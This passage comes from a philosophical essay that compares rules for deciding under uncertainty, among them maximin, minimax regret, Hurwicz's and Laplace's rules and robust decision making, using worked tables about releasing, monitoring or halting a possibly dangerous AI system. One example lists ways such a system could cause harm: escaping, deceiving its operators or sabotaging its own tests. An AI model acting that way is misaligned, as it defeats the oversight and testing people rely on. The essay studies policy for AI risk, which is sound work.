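In Gardiner's example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A person who knows nothing about the odds should take the second option, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of getting shot. His everyday example is buying insurance. He also thinks climate change meets the conditions, since the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could afford to stabilise emissions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes his claim that he has captured people's intuitions about precaution, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture them better.

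### Whether the conditions hold in Table 3

Table 3 meets the condition about probabilities by stipulation, and a harm of −100 may well be unacceptable. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because halting guarantees 0 and a developer who halts a harmless system gives up 100. If the 100 represents new medicines or cheap energy, few people could honestly say they care little about it. In that case, Gardiner's principle does not support halting, although maximin alone requires it.

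Halting is easier to defend when the system has little to offer, as in this variant:

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 5 | −100 |
| Monitor | 4 | −20 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

No act dominates another here either, but halting gives up at most 5, while releasing could lose 100. If the threat is credible, all of Gardiner's conditions plausibly hold, and maximin gives a sensible verdict where dominance gives none. That verdict still depends on the developer not knowing the probability of danger. If the developer learned that it was 1%, releasing the system would be best, whereas an argument from dominance would still hold.

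According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition about gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. A developer could then value the 100 in Table 3 highly and still refuse to risk a catastrophe for it. This strengthens the case against releasing the system, but not necessarily the case for halting it. If the −20 stands for an ordinary loss such as expensive repairs, gains can outweigh it, and Aldred's view gives the developer no reason to prefer halting to monitoring.

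Jon Elster, writing about nuclear power in 1983, proposed a condition that suits monitoring better. He held that maximin is appropriate when the options have the same best outcome. Monitoring and releasing meet this condition in Table 2, where both can yield 100. Monitoring weakly dominates in that table anyway, but Elster's condition can hold without dominance, because the two best outcomes may occur in different states. In Table 3, monitoring comes close to meeting the condition because it gives up only 10 of the 100, and it reduces the greatest harm from 100 to 20.

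However, to call a difference of 10 small, the developer has to measure outcomes, not just rank them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. If the numbers measure value, this seems far too cautious, unless something terrible happens between 6 and 5. Maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes, but judging whether Gardiner's conditions hold requires some sense of how much better or worse the outcomes are.

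Without the requirement that threats be realistic, anyone who could imagine a disaster could block any project. Hopster lists the names that other philosophers have given this requirement, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement" and Carter and Peterson's "de minimis requirement", named after the legal maxim about trifles. But if a realistic threat is one whose probability exceeds some small figure, the developer again needs at least a rough probability.

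David Resnik tries to avoid this by requiring plausibility instead. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts a threat as plausible when there are scientific arguments for the hypothesis behind it, such as its explanatory power or an analogy with known cases. He accepts that a plausible threat may be almost impossible. His test doesn't require probabilities, but someone who follows maximin must then give an almost impossible disaster as much weight as a likely one.

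### Why ignorance might justify caution

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. In 1937, John Maynard Keynes gave examples of uncertainty, including the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, and wrote, "We simply do not know." A new technology may be uncertain in the same way, because it has no record of failures from which to calculate a frequency and may interact with other systems in ways that nobody can foresee.

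People who cannot estimate the probability of harm may still know a good deal about what is at stake. They can ask how much worse one option could turn out than another, and how much they would give up by choosing the safer one. Suppose a food additive might cause widespread poisoning and its only merit is a brighter colour. A regulator can reasonably ban it without estimating any probability. If the additive could at worst upset a few stomachs and might prevent blindness in millions of children, the regulator could reasonably allow it. Comparing the stakes supports maximin in the first case and opposes it in the second, roughly as Gardiner's conditions would suggest. The regulator could also wait for better evidence, but that is unwise when the harm may occur first.

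One complaint is that such advice is trivial, since nobody needs a special principle to give up a brighter colour for safety. Greg Bognar argues that ordinary expected utility already covers these cases. He says that people with no information who treat the states as equally probable will make the decisions that Gardiner's principle recommends wherever it applies, and can handle other cases too. The numbers above fit his claim. With equal probabilities, the expected utilities in the variant table are −47.5 for releasing, −8 for monitoring and 0 for halting, so the developer halts. In Table 3, where the condition about gains fails, they are 0, 35 and 0, so the developer monitors.

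The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Bognar commits what Sven Ove Hansson calls the "tuxedo fallacy", treating an unfamiliar world as though it were a casino with known odds. Assigning equal probabilities creates an illusion of control and gives no special weight to catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of the claim that equal probabilities describe the world. But Bognar's procedure and Gardiner's recommend the same act in the cases Gardiner cares about, so the criticism does not show that using maximin would lead to better choices.

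Other defenders of precaution appeal to justice. Catriona McKinnon considers two ways climate policy could go wrong. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", people spend money on precautions that turn out to be pointless. In "Methane Nightmare", they take no precautions, and the Earth becomes barely habitable. If justice requires people to make the worst-off as well off as possible, and if it extends to future generations, then people must take precautions, however likely the money is to be wasted. Simon Caney adds that affluent people who take risks with the climate receive most of the benefits, while people whose rights are already insecure bear most of the harm.

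A similar complaint applies to companies that develop AI. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. He argues that developers of advanced AI expose everyone to a risk that nobody can estimate reliably, without asking first. He calls for democratic consent by a well-informed electorate, rather than a veto for every person, which would end most large engineering projects. This remedy differs from maximin because voters could knowingly accept a chance of disaster in return for the benefits.

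### Precaution in arguments about AI

Matthew Tokson, a law professor, applies maximin to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He is responding to the computer scientists who write *AI Snake Oil*, a publication sceptical of claims about extinction. They had argued that governments should not base policy on risks that nobody can quantify. Tokson replies that governments have long acted on such risks, for example in pandemics. He says that when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers can choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, which for AI means regulating now. He supported SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as a small step towards such regulation.

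It is doubtful that maximin supports so modest a bill. Safety requirements can make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out, as in this table:

| | Harmless | Dangerous, rules work | Dangerous, rules fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate | 90 | −20 | −100 |
| Do not regulate | 100 | −100 | −100 |

The worst outcome is −100 in both rows, so maximin ranks the two policies equally. Leximin favours regulation, because the next-worst outcome is −20 with regulation and −100 without it. But a government that wanted to improve the worst outcome would have to stop the development of such systems. This problem does not appear in Table 3, which gives monitoring a single score of −20 when the system is dangerous, as if monitoring could never fail completely.

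Tokson also uses probabilities. He cites a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something equivalent. He suggests that people can build such estimates from the probabilities of separate steps, such as developing AI more capable than humans and failing to align it with human goals. If these estimates are good enough to guide policy, Tokson does not need maximin to argue for regulation. Otherwise, he has to show in some other way that the threat is realistic, perhaps through his analogies with species that humans have driven to extinction.

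The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio combines precaution with probabilities more openly. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he writes that scientific decision theory, together with humility about what nobody knows, leads to the precautionary principle. He answers the charge that this is Pascal's wager again by saying that the probabilities are not tiny and the losses need not be infinite. He cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. Anyone who believes in expected utility could accept these reasons for caution, but they would not persuade someone who was confident that the risk was one in a billion. Maximin was supposed to justify caution even then, because it ignores how probable each outcome is.

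Bengio has a better answer to the problem of forgone gains. He says slowing down might mean finding a cure for cancer "a bit later", while researchers learn how to control the risks. If halting the system in Table 3 only postponed its benefits, halting a harmless system might be worth 80 instead of 0. The developer would then give up at most 20 to avoid a possible loss of 100, and could satisfy Gardiner's condition about gains much more easily. This assumes that researchers will eventually learn which systems are harmless. If they never do, either the halt becomes permanent and the whole benefit is lost, or the developer lifts it and faces the original choice again.

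A government also has to decide what counts as a single choice before it applies any precautionary rule. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, adopts Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks from AI. A decisive risk is the chance of an abrupt disaster caused by agents with central control over the means, as in a nuclear war. An accumulative risk grows as AI systems spread through connected institutions and weaken them, until a shock causes a collapse. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, in which banks gradually run down their reserves but remain stable until they reach a tipping point.

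Vredenburgh takes the precautionary principle to rule out policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. One additional AI system may add almost nothing to that likelihood and bring real benefits, so the principle favours releasing it. The same is true of the next system, and the one after that. Yet if a government considers all these releases together, the principle may well forbid them. Vredenburgh finds nothing in the principle that settles whether to assess releases separately or together, and she expects politicians to assess them separately, given their record on climate change. She thinks decisive risks can build up in the same way, if each slightly more advanced system adds a little to the probability of extinction.

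The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a probability of extinction of up to 2% in return for the benefits of continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model, because if every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to have perished after 35 releases.

Under strict maximin, the worst possible outcome counts however unlikely it is, but the result also depends on whether the rule is applied to each release separately or to all of them together. If the systems already in use could together cause a collapse, then collapse is the worst outcome whether or not a developer releases another, so applying maximin to each release separately gives no reason to stop.

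### Harsanyi's charge of absurdity

Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In his best-known example, a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago, but the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker should stay because death is worse than a dull job, however rare crashes are and however good the Chicago job is.

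Gardiner's conditions exclude Harsanyi's example, because airline records provide a reliable probability and the New Yorker cares a great deal about the better job. Without the records, the advice would seem less absurd, since a person with no idea whether planes usually arrive might sensibly stay at home. But a defender who appeals to the New Yorker's interest in the better job must also count the developer's interest in the 100 in Table 3. The conditions protect maximin from Harsanyi's example by limiting it to cases in which the chooser cares little about what safety requires giving up, and people rarely argue about those cases.

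Dropping the condition about gains would make maximin very demanding. A government might face twenty credible threats of catastrophe, all of unknown probability, and be able to remove each one for a twentieth of its budget. It might also know that certain diseases will kill thousands of people every year. If it removed all twenty threats, it would have no money left for the diseases.

Economists have also objected that only infinitely risk-averse people would follow maximin, since they would refuse any chance of a larger gain if it lowered the guaranteed minimum at all. This objection is less convincing, because judging how risk-averse people are requires knowing what probabilities they assign, and maximin is a rule for people who assign none. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, thinks that defenders of precaution should nevertheless rely on risk-avoidance,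 which means paying extra attention to worse scenarios even when the probabilities are precise. She also describes versions that give worse scenarios more attention but not all of it. A developer using such a version could be cautious about Table 3 without ignoring the 100.

### Peterson's charge of inconsistency

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) argues that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He proves two theorems, each showing that a precautionary rule conflicts with other conditions that reasonable choices seem to satisfy. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) derives both conflicts from weaker assumptions. His versions of the theorems apply even to people who cannot say which of two events is more likely or which of two outcomes is better.

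Peterson's first theorem concerns a rule with two parts. If one act is more likely than another to be fatal, choose the other, and if they are equally likely to be fatal, treat them as equally good. Consider two policies, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe:

| | Kills a million | Kills a billion | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Policy B | 1% | 9% | 90% |

The rule treats the policies as equally good, but Policy A is clearly better by the condition that a worse outcome should be less likely if everything else is equal, so the rule and the condition are inconsistent. Defenders of precaution can avoid the inconsistency by giving up the part of the rule about ties, and Stewart acknowledges that they may want to consider other factors when the chances of catastrophe are equal.

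The rule in Peterson's other theorem is harder to give up. It requires people to reject the more dangerous of two acts, but only when that act is sufficiently more likely to be fatal, the fatal outcomes are equally bad, and none is negligibly unlikely. Peterson contrasts this with an "Archimedean" condition, under which a better prospect among the nonfatal outcomes can compensate for some increase in the chance of a fatal one. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of catastrophe and otherwise a poor result, while another has a 3% chance and otherwise an excellent result. If two percentage points is a sufficient difference, the precautionary rule forbids the second policy, however excellent its result. Stewart's version of the Archimedean condition requires only that the more dangerous act be acceptable in at least one such pair.

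Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, replies that people who believe in precaution reject this trade-off from the start because they do not think ordinary benefits and catastrophes can be measured on a common scale. In a second reply, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, he maintains that Peterson has not made his case. In his view, whether to accept the trade-off depends on how people value outcomes, not on whether they are rational.

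A theorem cannot force anyone to accept its premises. But Stewart argues that his condition does not assume that all outcomes are comparable, and that the contradiction follows if even one benefit justifies a significant increase in the chance of catastrophe. To avoid it, a defender of precaution has to say that no benefit ever justifies such an increase. If "significant" covers very small increases, this rule could stop a robot from driving to fetch a coffee.

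Neither theorem refutes maximin directly, since the precautionary rules in them compare likelihoods and maximin does not. But maximin conflicts with the condition that worse outcomes should be less likely. A developer who fits a second lock to a containment room knows that escape has become less likely, even without knowing how likely it was before. Escape is still possible, so maximin gives the developer no reason to fit the lock. Gardiner could answer that his principle is only for people who know less than this. But safety engineers often know which of two designs is safer without knowing how safe either is.

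Stewart describes a way to use such partial knowledge. The chooser starts with a range of admissible probabilities and keeps only the acts that are best under at least one of them. From these, the chooser picks the act whose lowest expected utility across the range is highest, a rule known as Γ-maximin. This rule has awkward consequences too, since the engineer who would have paid to avoid a free test was following it. The procedure reduces to maximising expected utility when the range contains a single probability, and Γ-maximin becomes ordinary maximin when no probability is excluded.

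In Table 3, a developer who cannot rule out any probability of danger therefore halts the system, as before. But suppose the developer can narrow the probability of danger to between 5% and 40%. Halting is not the best option anywhere in that range, so the developer discards it. The lowest expected utility in the range is 20 for releasing and 46 for monitoring, so the developer monitors. The developer would halt only if they could not rule out a probability of danger above about 82%.

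## The case for limiting regret

Stewart's procedure makes maximin less extreme by using some information about probabilities. In 1951 the American statistician Leonard Savage proposed another remedy, minimax regret, which needs no probabilities.

Savage made the proposal while reviewing a book by Wald. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, quotes him as calling maximin "ultrapessimistic" and objecting that it can lead people to ignore any amount of relevant evidence. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, illustrates the objection with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it loses the owner 1 unit of utility, while using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under maximin the owner should throw the ladder away, since that loses no more than 1. Any test that a defective ladder might pass leaves some chance of injury, so the owner should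 throw the ladder away however well it does in tests, which Savage thought absurd.

The imperfect test from the discussion of Good's theorem raises the same problem. A developer who releases the system only if it passes the test gets 90 on average if the system is harmless and −10 if it is dangerous. Halting at once guarantees 0, so a developer who applies maximin to these averages halts without looking at the result.

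### Calculating regret

The regret of an act in a state is the difference between the best utility available in that state and the utility the act yields there. Savage preferred to call this difference "loss", because he thought "regret" too emotional and likely to suggest that the chooser always finds out about it. In symbols, the minimax regret rule selects the act a that minimises

max over s of [max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s)]

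where b ranges over all the available acts, including a itself.

In Table 3, the best available utility is 100 if the system is harmless, from releasing it, and 0 if it is dangerous, from halting it. Subtracting each act's utility from these figures gives the regrets:

| | Regret if harmless | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Monitor | 10 | 20 | 20 |
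| Halt | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The developer should therefore monitor. Maximin counts only the harm that halting avoids, whereas minimax regret also counts the benefit that halting gives up.

A developer with no probabilities can also use the rule, unlike Good's theorem, to decide what to do with the imperfect test. Following the test has an average regret of 10 in either state, while releasing or halting without it can lead to a regret of 100.

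Small imperfections matter much less under this rule than under dominance. In the off-switch game, deferring to a human who never errs leads to no regret in either state. The largest regret from deferring rises to 1 if asking lowers the payoff by 1, and to 5 if the human errs one time in ten. Acting at once can lead to a regret of 50, and switching off to a regret of 10, so the robot should defer in all these cases.

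Minimax regret also supports the modest regulation that Tokson wanted and maximin could not justify. In the table for his argument, when the rules fail, the result is −100 with or without them, so neither policy has any regret. The largest regret from regulating is 10, the cost of the rules when AI is harmless. The largest regret from not regulating is 80, from the harm that working rules would have prevented. Savage makes a similar point with a guessing game in which the player pays a tax or receives a bonus whatever they guess, so the payment gives no reason to prefer one guess to another.

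However, minimax regret recommends a moderate option such as monitoring only when the stakes are moderate. It recommends monitoring in Table 3 because the harm that monitoring fails to prevent, 20, is smaller than the benefit that halting forgoes, 100. If every harm were a thousand times larger, the regret from monitoring could reach 20,000, while the regret from halting still could not exceed 100. The developer would then halt, as under maximin. If the benefits were a thousand times larger and the harms unchanged, the developer would release the system without monitoring. Anyone using the rule therefore needs to know roughly how large the benefits and harms are, which dominance does not require.

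### How much authority the rule has

Savage did not think anyone could defend minimax regret in every case. He imagined an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Taking the bet and declining it have the same largest regret, so under his version of the rule, which allows random choices, people should toss a coin. But Savage thought his readers would see a bet against obsolescence as a very sound investment. The rule does not take probabilities into account, even when there is good evidence about them.

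He found the rule more acceptable when its largest regret is small compared with what could be lost by choosing other serious options. Someone unsure of the probabilities might then point out that the chosen act cannot fall far short of the best option. He thought this is often the case because observation can be cheap even when the stakes are high. His argument fits testing and monitoring well, provided they are cheap and catch most of the danger.

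In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski (2025) describe a decision in two steps. The chooser first discards any act that another act weakly dominates, a step that nearly all researchers accept. The chooser then needs a rule for choosing among the remaining acts. The main candidates are maximising expected utility with subjective probabilities, maximin and minimax regret.

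Dominitz and Manski do not rank the three. They hold that decision theory allows all of them as reasonable and that the choice depends on the decision maker's preferences. They have argued elsewhere for minimax regret in statistical work, because an act with low maximum regret is never far from the best available. That property is attractive, but it is not a reason for a developer to choose minimax regret if the developer cares more about avoiding disaster than about staying close to the best result.

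### The added option

The standard objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the others. Suppose the developer in Table 3 could also publish the system for anyone to copy, with no means of recalling it. This wide release would yield 300 if the system is harmless and −400 if it is dangerous.

| | Harmless | Dangerous | Regret if harmless | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
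|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 300 | −400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Release | 100 | −100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Monitor | 90 | −20 | 210 | 20 | 210 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Wide release has by far the largest regret, so a developer following the rule would not choose it. But it raises the best available utility in the harmless state from 100 to 300, which adds 200 to the regret of every other act in that state. Release now has the smallest maximum regret, 200, and monitoring is second with 210. A developer who would have monitored the system therefore releases it without monitoring, because a more reckless option has been added.

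The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He thought that under any reasonable rule, an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the rest. Savage conceded that it would be odd for a customer who preferred chicken to duck when there was no goose to tell the butcher, "Seeing that you have geese, I'll take a duck". In safety decisions, this could be dangerous. If a regulator followed the rule, a company that wanted to drop its monitoring could get permission by adding an even riskier proposal to its application.

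Defenders of minimax regret reply that consistency between different lists of options is not what a decision maker wants. *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge* (Manski 2008) gives the example of a farmer choosing a crop, who wants to do well with the crops available and has no reason to care what the rule would recommend from some other list. Manski adds that Chernoff appealed only to intuition and never showed that minimax regret makes people worse off. In his 2019 paper, he notes that when the rule selects a single act, no other available act weakly dominates it.

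Savage replied more modestly that nobody he knew claimed the rule picks the best act, and that it was a rule of thumb for people who cannot say which act is best. He also thought the reversal looks natural when a group has to compromise. For example, a banquet committee about to settle on chicken might learn that goose is available and agree on duck instead.

Manski's reply works better for the farmer than for the regulator. The seed merchant's catalogue determines the farmer's options, but a regulator's list depends on what applicants propose and which proposals the regulator treats as serious. The assurance about dominance is also weaker than it sounds, because although none of the other three acts dominates release, a lottery with a 10% chance of wide release and a 90% chance of monitoring does. The lottery's average payoff is 111 if the system is harmless and −58 if it is dangerous, both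 better than the payoffs from release.

Release is also never the best of the four acts, whatever the probability of danger. Wide release has a higher expected utility than release whenever that probability is below 40%, and monitoring does whenever it is above about 11%. If the developer may randomise, as Savage allowed, then under the rule it should no longer choose release, but wide release with a probability of about 32% and monitoring otherwise, which is not very reassuring.

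A regulator could avoid the problem by removing wide release from the list before calculating any regrets. Dominance doesn't justify this, because wide release is the best act if the system is harmless. But the regulator could exclude any act that might cost more than, say, 150, much as Gardiner's principle rules out unacceptable outcomes. Monitoring would then win again. The regulator would have to set the limit before seeing the applications, or the dispute would become one about where to set it.

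### Hurwicz's rule

A chooser can avoid this reversal by scoring each act on its own outcomes alone. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed such a rule in 1951, for people with too little evidence to assign probabilities. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains it in a blog post, *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*. The chooser picks a weight α between 0 and 1 and gives each act the score

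α × (best utility) + (1 − α) × (worst utility)

If the weight α is 0, the rule is the same as maximin, and if α is 1, only the best outcome counts. In Table 3, releasing scores 200α − 100, monitoring scores 110α − 20 and halting scores 0. Monitoring wins if α is between about 0.18 and 0.89. A more pessimistic developer halts the system, and a more optimistic one releases it. Adding wide release as an option cannot change how these three acts compare, but wide release wins if α is above about 0.64.

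That wide middle range supports monitoring less than it seems to. No act in Table 3 turns out better when the system is dangerous, so the developer gets the same scores by treating 1 − α as the probability of danger. The limits of the range correspond to probabilities of about 82% and 11%. But a probability should be based on evidence, whereas α expresses how hopeful the chooser is, so two developers with the same evidence could disagree about whether to monitor without either making a mistake.

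When there are more than two states, Hurwicz's rule can also leave out the benefit of a safeguard. In the table for Tokson's argument, the two policies have equal worst outcomes and not regulating has the higher best outcome, so the rule ranks not regulating higher for any α above 0. The 80 units of harm that regulation prevents when it works do not affect the scores.

Replacing the formula with another one does not necessarily help. Pettigrew sets out a version of a theorem by Hurwicz, later refined with Kenneth Arrow, about preferences that meet four harmless-looking conditions. The preferences are transitive, respect dominance in a weak sense, depend on which utilities an act can yield but not on which states yield them, and stay the same when someone splits a state in two without changing any outcome. Anyone with such preferences must be indifferent between two acts that have the same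 best and worst outcomes, even if one has better outcomes in between. Pettigrew now thinks that attending only to the extremes is too restrictive.

### Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule takes every outcome into account by treating the states as equally probable and maximising expected utility. Bognar defends this rule against Gardiner, and it favours monitoring in Table 3.

But the result depends on how the developer divides up the states. A dangerous system might cause harm by escaping, deceiving its operators, sabotaging its own tests, helping a criminal or being stolen. Suppose the developer lists these as five separate states, with the same utilities as before. The probability of danger rises from one half to five sixths, and the expected utilities become about −67 for releasing, −1.7 for monitoring and 0 for halting. The developer now halts the system, although the only change is a more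 detailed description of the danger. Listing nine harmless states and one dangerous one would instead favour release.

Maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule do not have this problem, because repeating a column changes no maximum or minimum. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that this does not make them better than Laplace's rule. He proves that any rule unaffected by splitting states must violate some other plausible condition. His proof uses three acts and a state that someone has split in two:

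| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Act B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Act C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the split, A yields 2 and 1 while B yields 1 and 2. If the chooser has no reason to think either state more probable, they should be indifferent between A and B. If splitting a state makes no difference, they should still be indifferent between A and B in the table above. B and C should also tie, because swapping the first and last columns turns one into the other. If adding an option does not affect existing comparisons and indifference is transitive, A and C must tie too. But C weakly dominates A, since it is better in state 2a and equal elsewhere.

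Every rule must therefore violate at least one condition. Minimax regret violates the condition about added options, as the wide release example shows. It can also rank a weakly dominated act equal to the act that dominates it, as with the three acts above, which all have a largest regret of 1. This is why Savage told people to discard dominated acts as well. Laplace's rule satisfies these conditions but violates the one about splitting states.

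Gustafsson is right that opponents of a rule cannot reject it because it is sensitive to the list of states while ignoring the defects of their own rule. But his theorem doesn't show how many states a developer should list. He considers separating two states only if some possible act would have different outcomes in them, then notes that this would probably create an enormous number of states. Dominitz and Manski think that deciding intelligently is largely a matter of specifying the states realistically, without assuming knowledge nobody has or disregarding credible information. A list can also leave out a state that matters, which is a problem for every rule discussed here.

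### Testing policies across many futures

Climate researchers have had to choose among policies when experts disagree about the underlying models as well as the probabilities. They use integrated assessment models, which represent the economy and the climate together. The review *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) finds maximin often too conservative for this purpose and describes several uses of minimax regret. In one, Iverson (2012) applied the rule to a well-known climate model without assigning probabilities to how strongly temperature responds to emissions or how much damage warming does.

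*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the rule on a larger scale. The researchers built 100 model structures from the published literature and used them to generate candidate policies. Within each structure, they averaged over the uncertain numbers. They assigned no probabilities to the structures themselves and ranked the policies by their largest regret across all 100. As the title indicates, accounting for disagreement between models favours faster cuts in emissions. The method uses probabilities where there is some basis for them and minimax regret elsewhere. It relies on the published models being a fair selection, since one extreme model could determine the largest regret.

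Robust decision making is a broader approach that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes using computers to test a strategy against a great many plausible futures and find the conditions that matter for policy. Analysts usually look for a strategy that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

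Suppose a developer applies this to the acts in Table 3 but is unsure about the numbers. The benefit of a harmless system might be from 50 to 150 units, and monitoring would reduce it by a tenth. A dangerous system would do 100 units of harm, and monitoring might prevent from 50% to 95% of that. The developer considers a result acceptable if it is at most 30 units worse than the best available.

Releasing is then acceptable only when the system is harmless, and halting only when it is dangerous. Monitoring is acceptable when the system is harmless, because the loss is at most 15, and when the system is dangerous if it prevents at least 70% of the harm. The developer now knows that the case for monitoring depends on reaching 70%, and can test whether the monitoring does so or try to improve it. This is more useful than a bare recommendation to monitor, and it doesn't require a probability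 of danger.

The developer did need a threshold for what counts as acceptable. With a limit of 10, monitoring would fail in many of the harmless futures too. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine the principle behind the method, which they call robust satisficing, and use decision theory and voting theory to compare ways of stating it. The exact statement matters because an analyst who prefers the strategy that is acceptable in the largest share of modelled futures in effect gives each future equal weight. The analyst could then change the answer by running more simulations of one kind, just as splitting a state changes the answer under Laplace's rule.

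*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) uses robust decision making to criticise responsible scaling policies, in which companies commit to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. It argues that these policies are good at controlling whether a single company deploys a model, but weak when an emergency requires companies and governments to act together. Proposals for coordination and crisis management remain sparse. The criticism is plausible, because a company can follow its own policy perfectly and still be unprepared for an accident that begins elsewhere. Comparing particular remedies, as the climate researchers compared emissions policies, would require models of how such an accident spreads and how quickly other organisations respond.

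## The case for using probabilities anyway

A developer who tests a safeguard against many possible futures still has to decide how much weight to give the futures in which it does badly. The obvious way is to ask how probable they are. Defenders of probabilities argue that a rough estimate is enough, and that refusing to give one is no safer, because each act in Table 3 is the best choice only for a certain range of probabilities.

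### Break-even probabilities

Let p be the probability that the system in Table 3 is dangerous. The expected utilities are:

- Release: 100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p
- Monitor: 90(1 − p) − 20p = 90 − 110p
- Halt: 0

Monitoring beats releasing when 90 − 110p is greater than 100 − 200p, which means p is above 1/9. It beats halting when 90 − 110p is greater than 0, which means p is below 9/11. A developer who maximises expected utility therefore releases the system if the probability of danger is below about 11%, halts it if the probability is above about 82%, and monitors it in between.

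The same calculation works for other safeguards. If a safeguard costs c when the system is harmless and prevents h units of harm when it is dangerous, it is worth having when ph is greater than (1 − p)c, or

p > c / (c + h)

For monitoring, c is 10 and h is 80, so the break-even probability is 10/90. A free safeguard has a break-even probability of zero, so an argument from weak dominance doesn't need probabilities. A safeguard that costs 10 and prevents 80,000 units of harm is worth having if the probability of danger is above about 1 in 8,000, so its owner doesn't need to know whether that probability is 1% or 40%.

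Someone who follows maximin could object that they halt the system without believing that danger is more than 82% likely. That is fair, since people can choose for reasons other than expected utility. But the calculation shows that if danger is 30% likely, halting gives up 57 units of expected utility compared with monitoring. A developer who thinks 82% is absurdly high for their own system has a reason not to halt it, even if they can't offer a better figure.

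### What a range of probabilities can settle

Suppose the developer can say only that the probability of danger, p, is between 5% and 50%. Each act's expected utility changes at a constant rate as p rises, so its highest and lowest values are at the ends of the range.

| | Expected utility at 5% | Expected utility at 50% | Lowest in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor | 84.5 | 35 | 35 |
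| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halting is never the best act in this range, so the developer can rule it out. Releasing is best from 5% to 11% and monitoring is best from 11% to 50%, so the developer cannot choose between them from the range alone. Under Stewart's procedure, monitoring wins by 35 to 0. Minimax regret, applied to these expected utilities, also favors monitoring, because monitoring falls at most 5.5 short of the best act and releasing can fall 35 short.

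A bolder developer could instead compare the options' highest expected utilities and release the system, so the choice of monitoring still depends partly on an attitude to risk. Better evidence could remove that dependence. If the developer learned that the probability was at least 12%, monitoring would be best throughout the range and the developer would need no further rule. Learning that it was at most 30% would change nothing. The developer therefore knows to investigate whether the probability is below 11%.

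### Jones's model of spending against extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to a whole country. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person.

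In the model, a representative person divides their income between consumption and spending on safety. At the end of a period, ten years in the baseline, AI either causes extinction or does not. If the person spends x, the probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Jones gives no weight to future generations and takes the development of AI as given.

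The best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different figures:

| Assumption | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
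| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The model has a break-even point too. Jones shows that the best level of spending is zero when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

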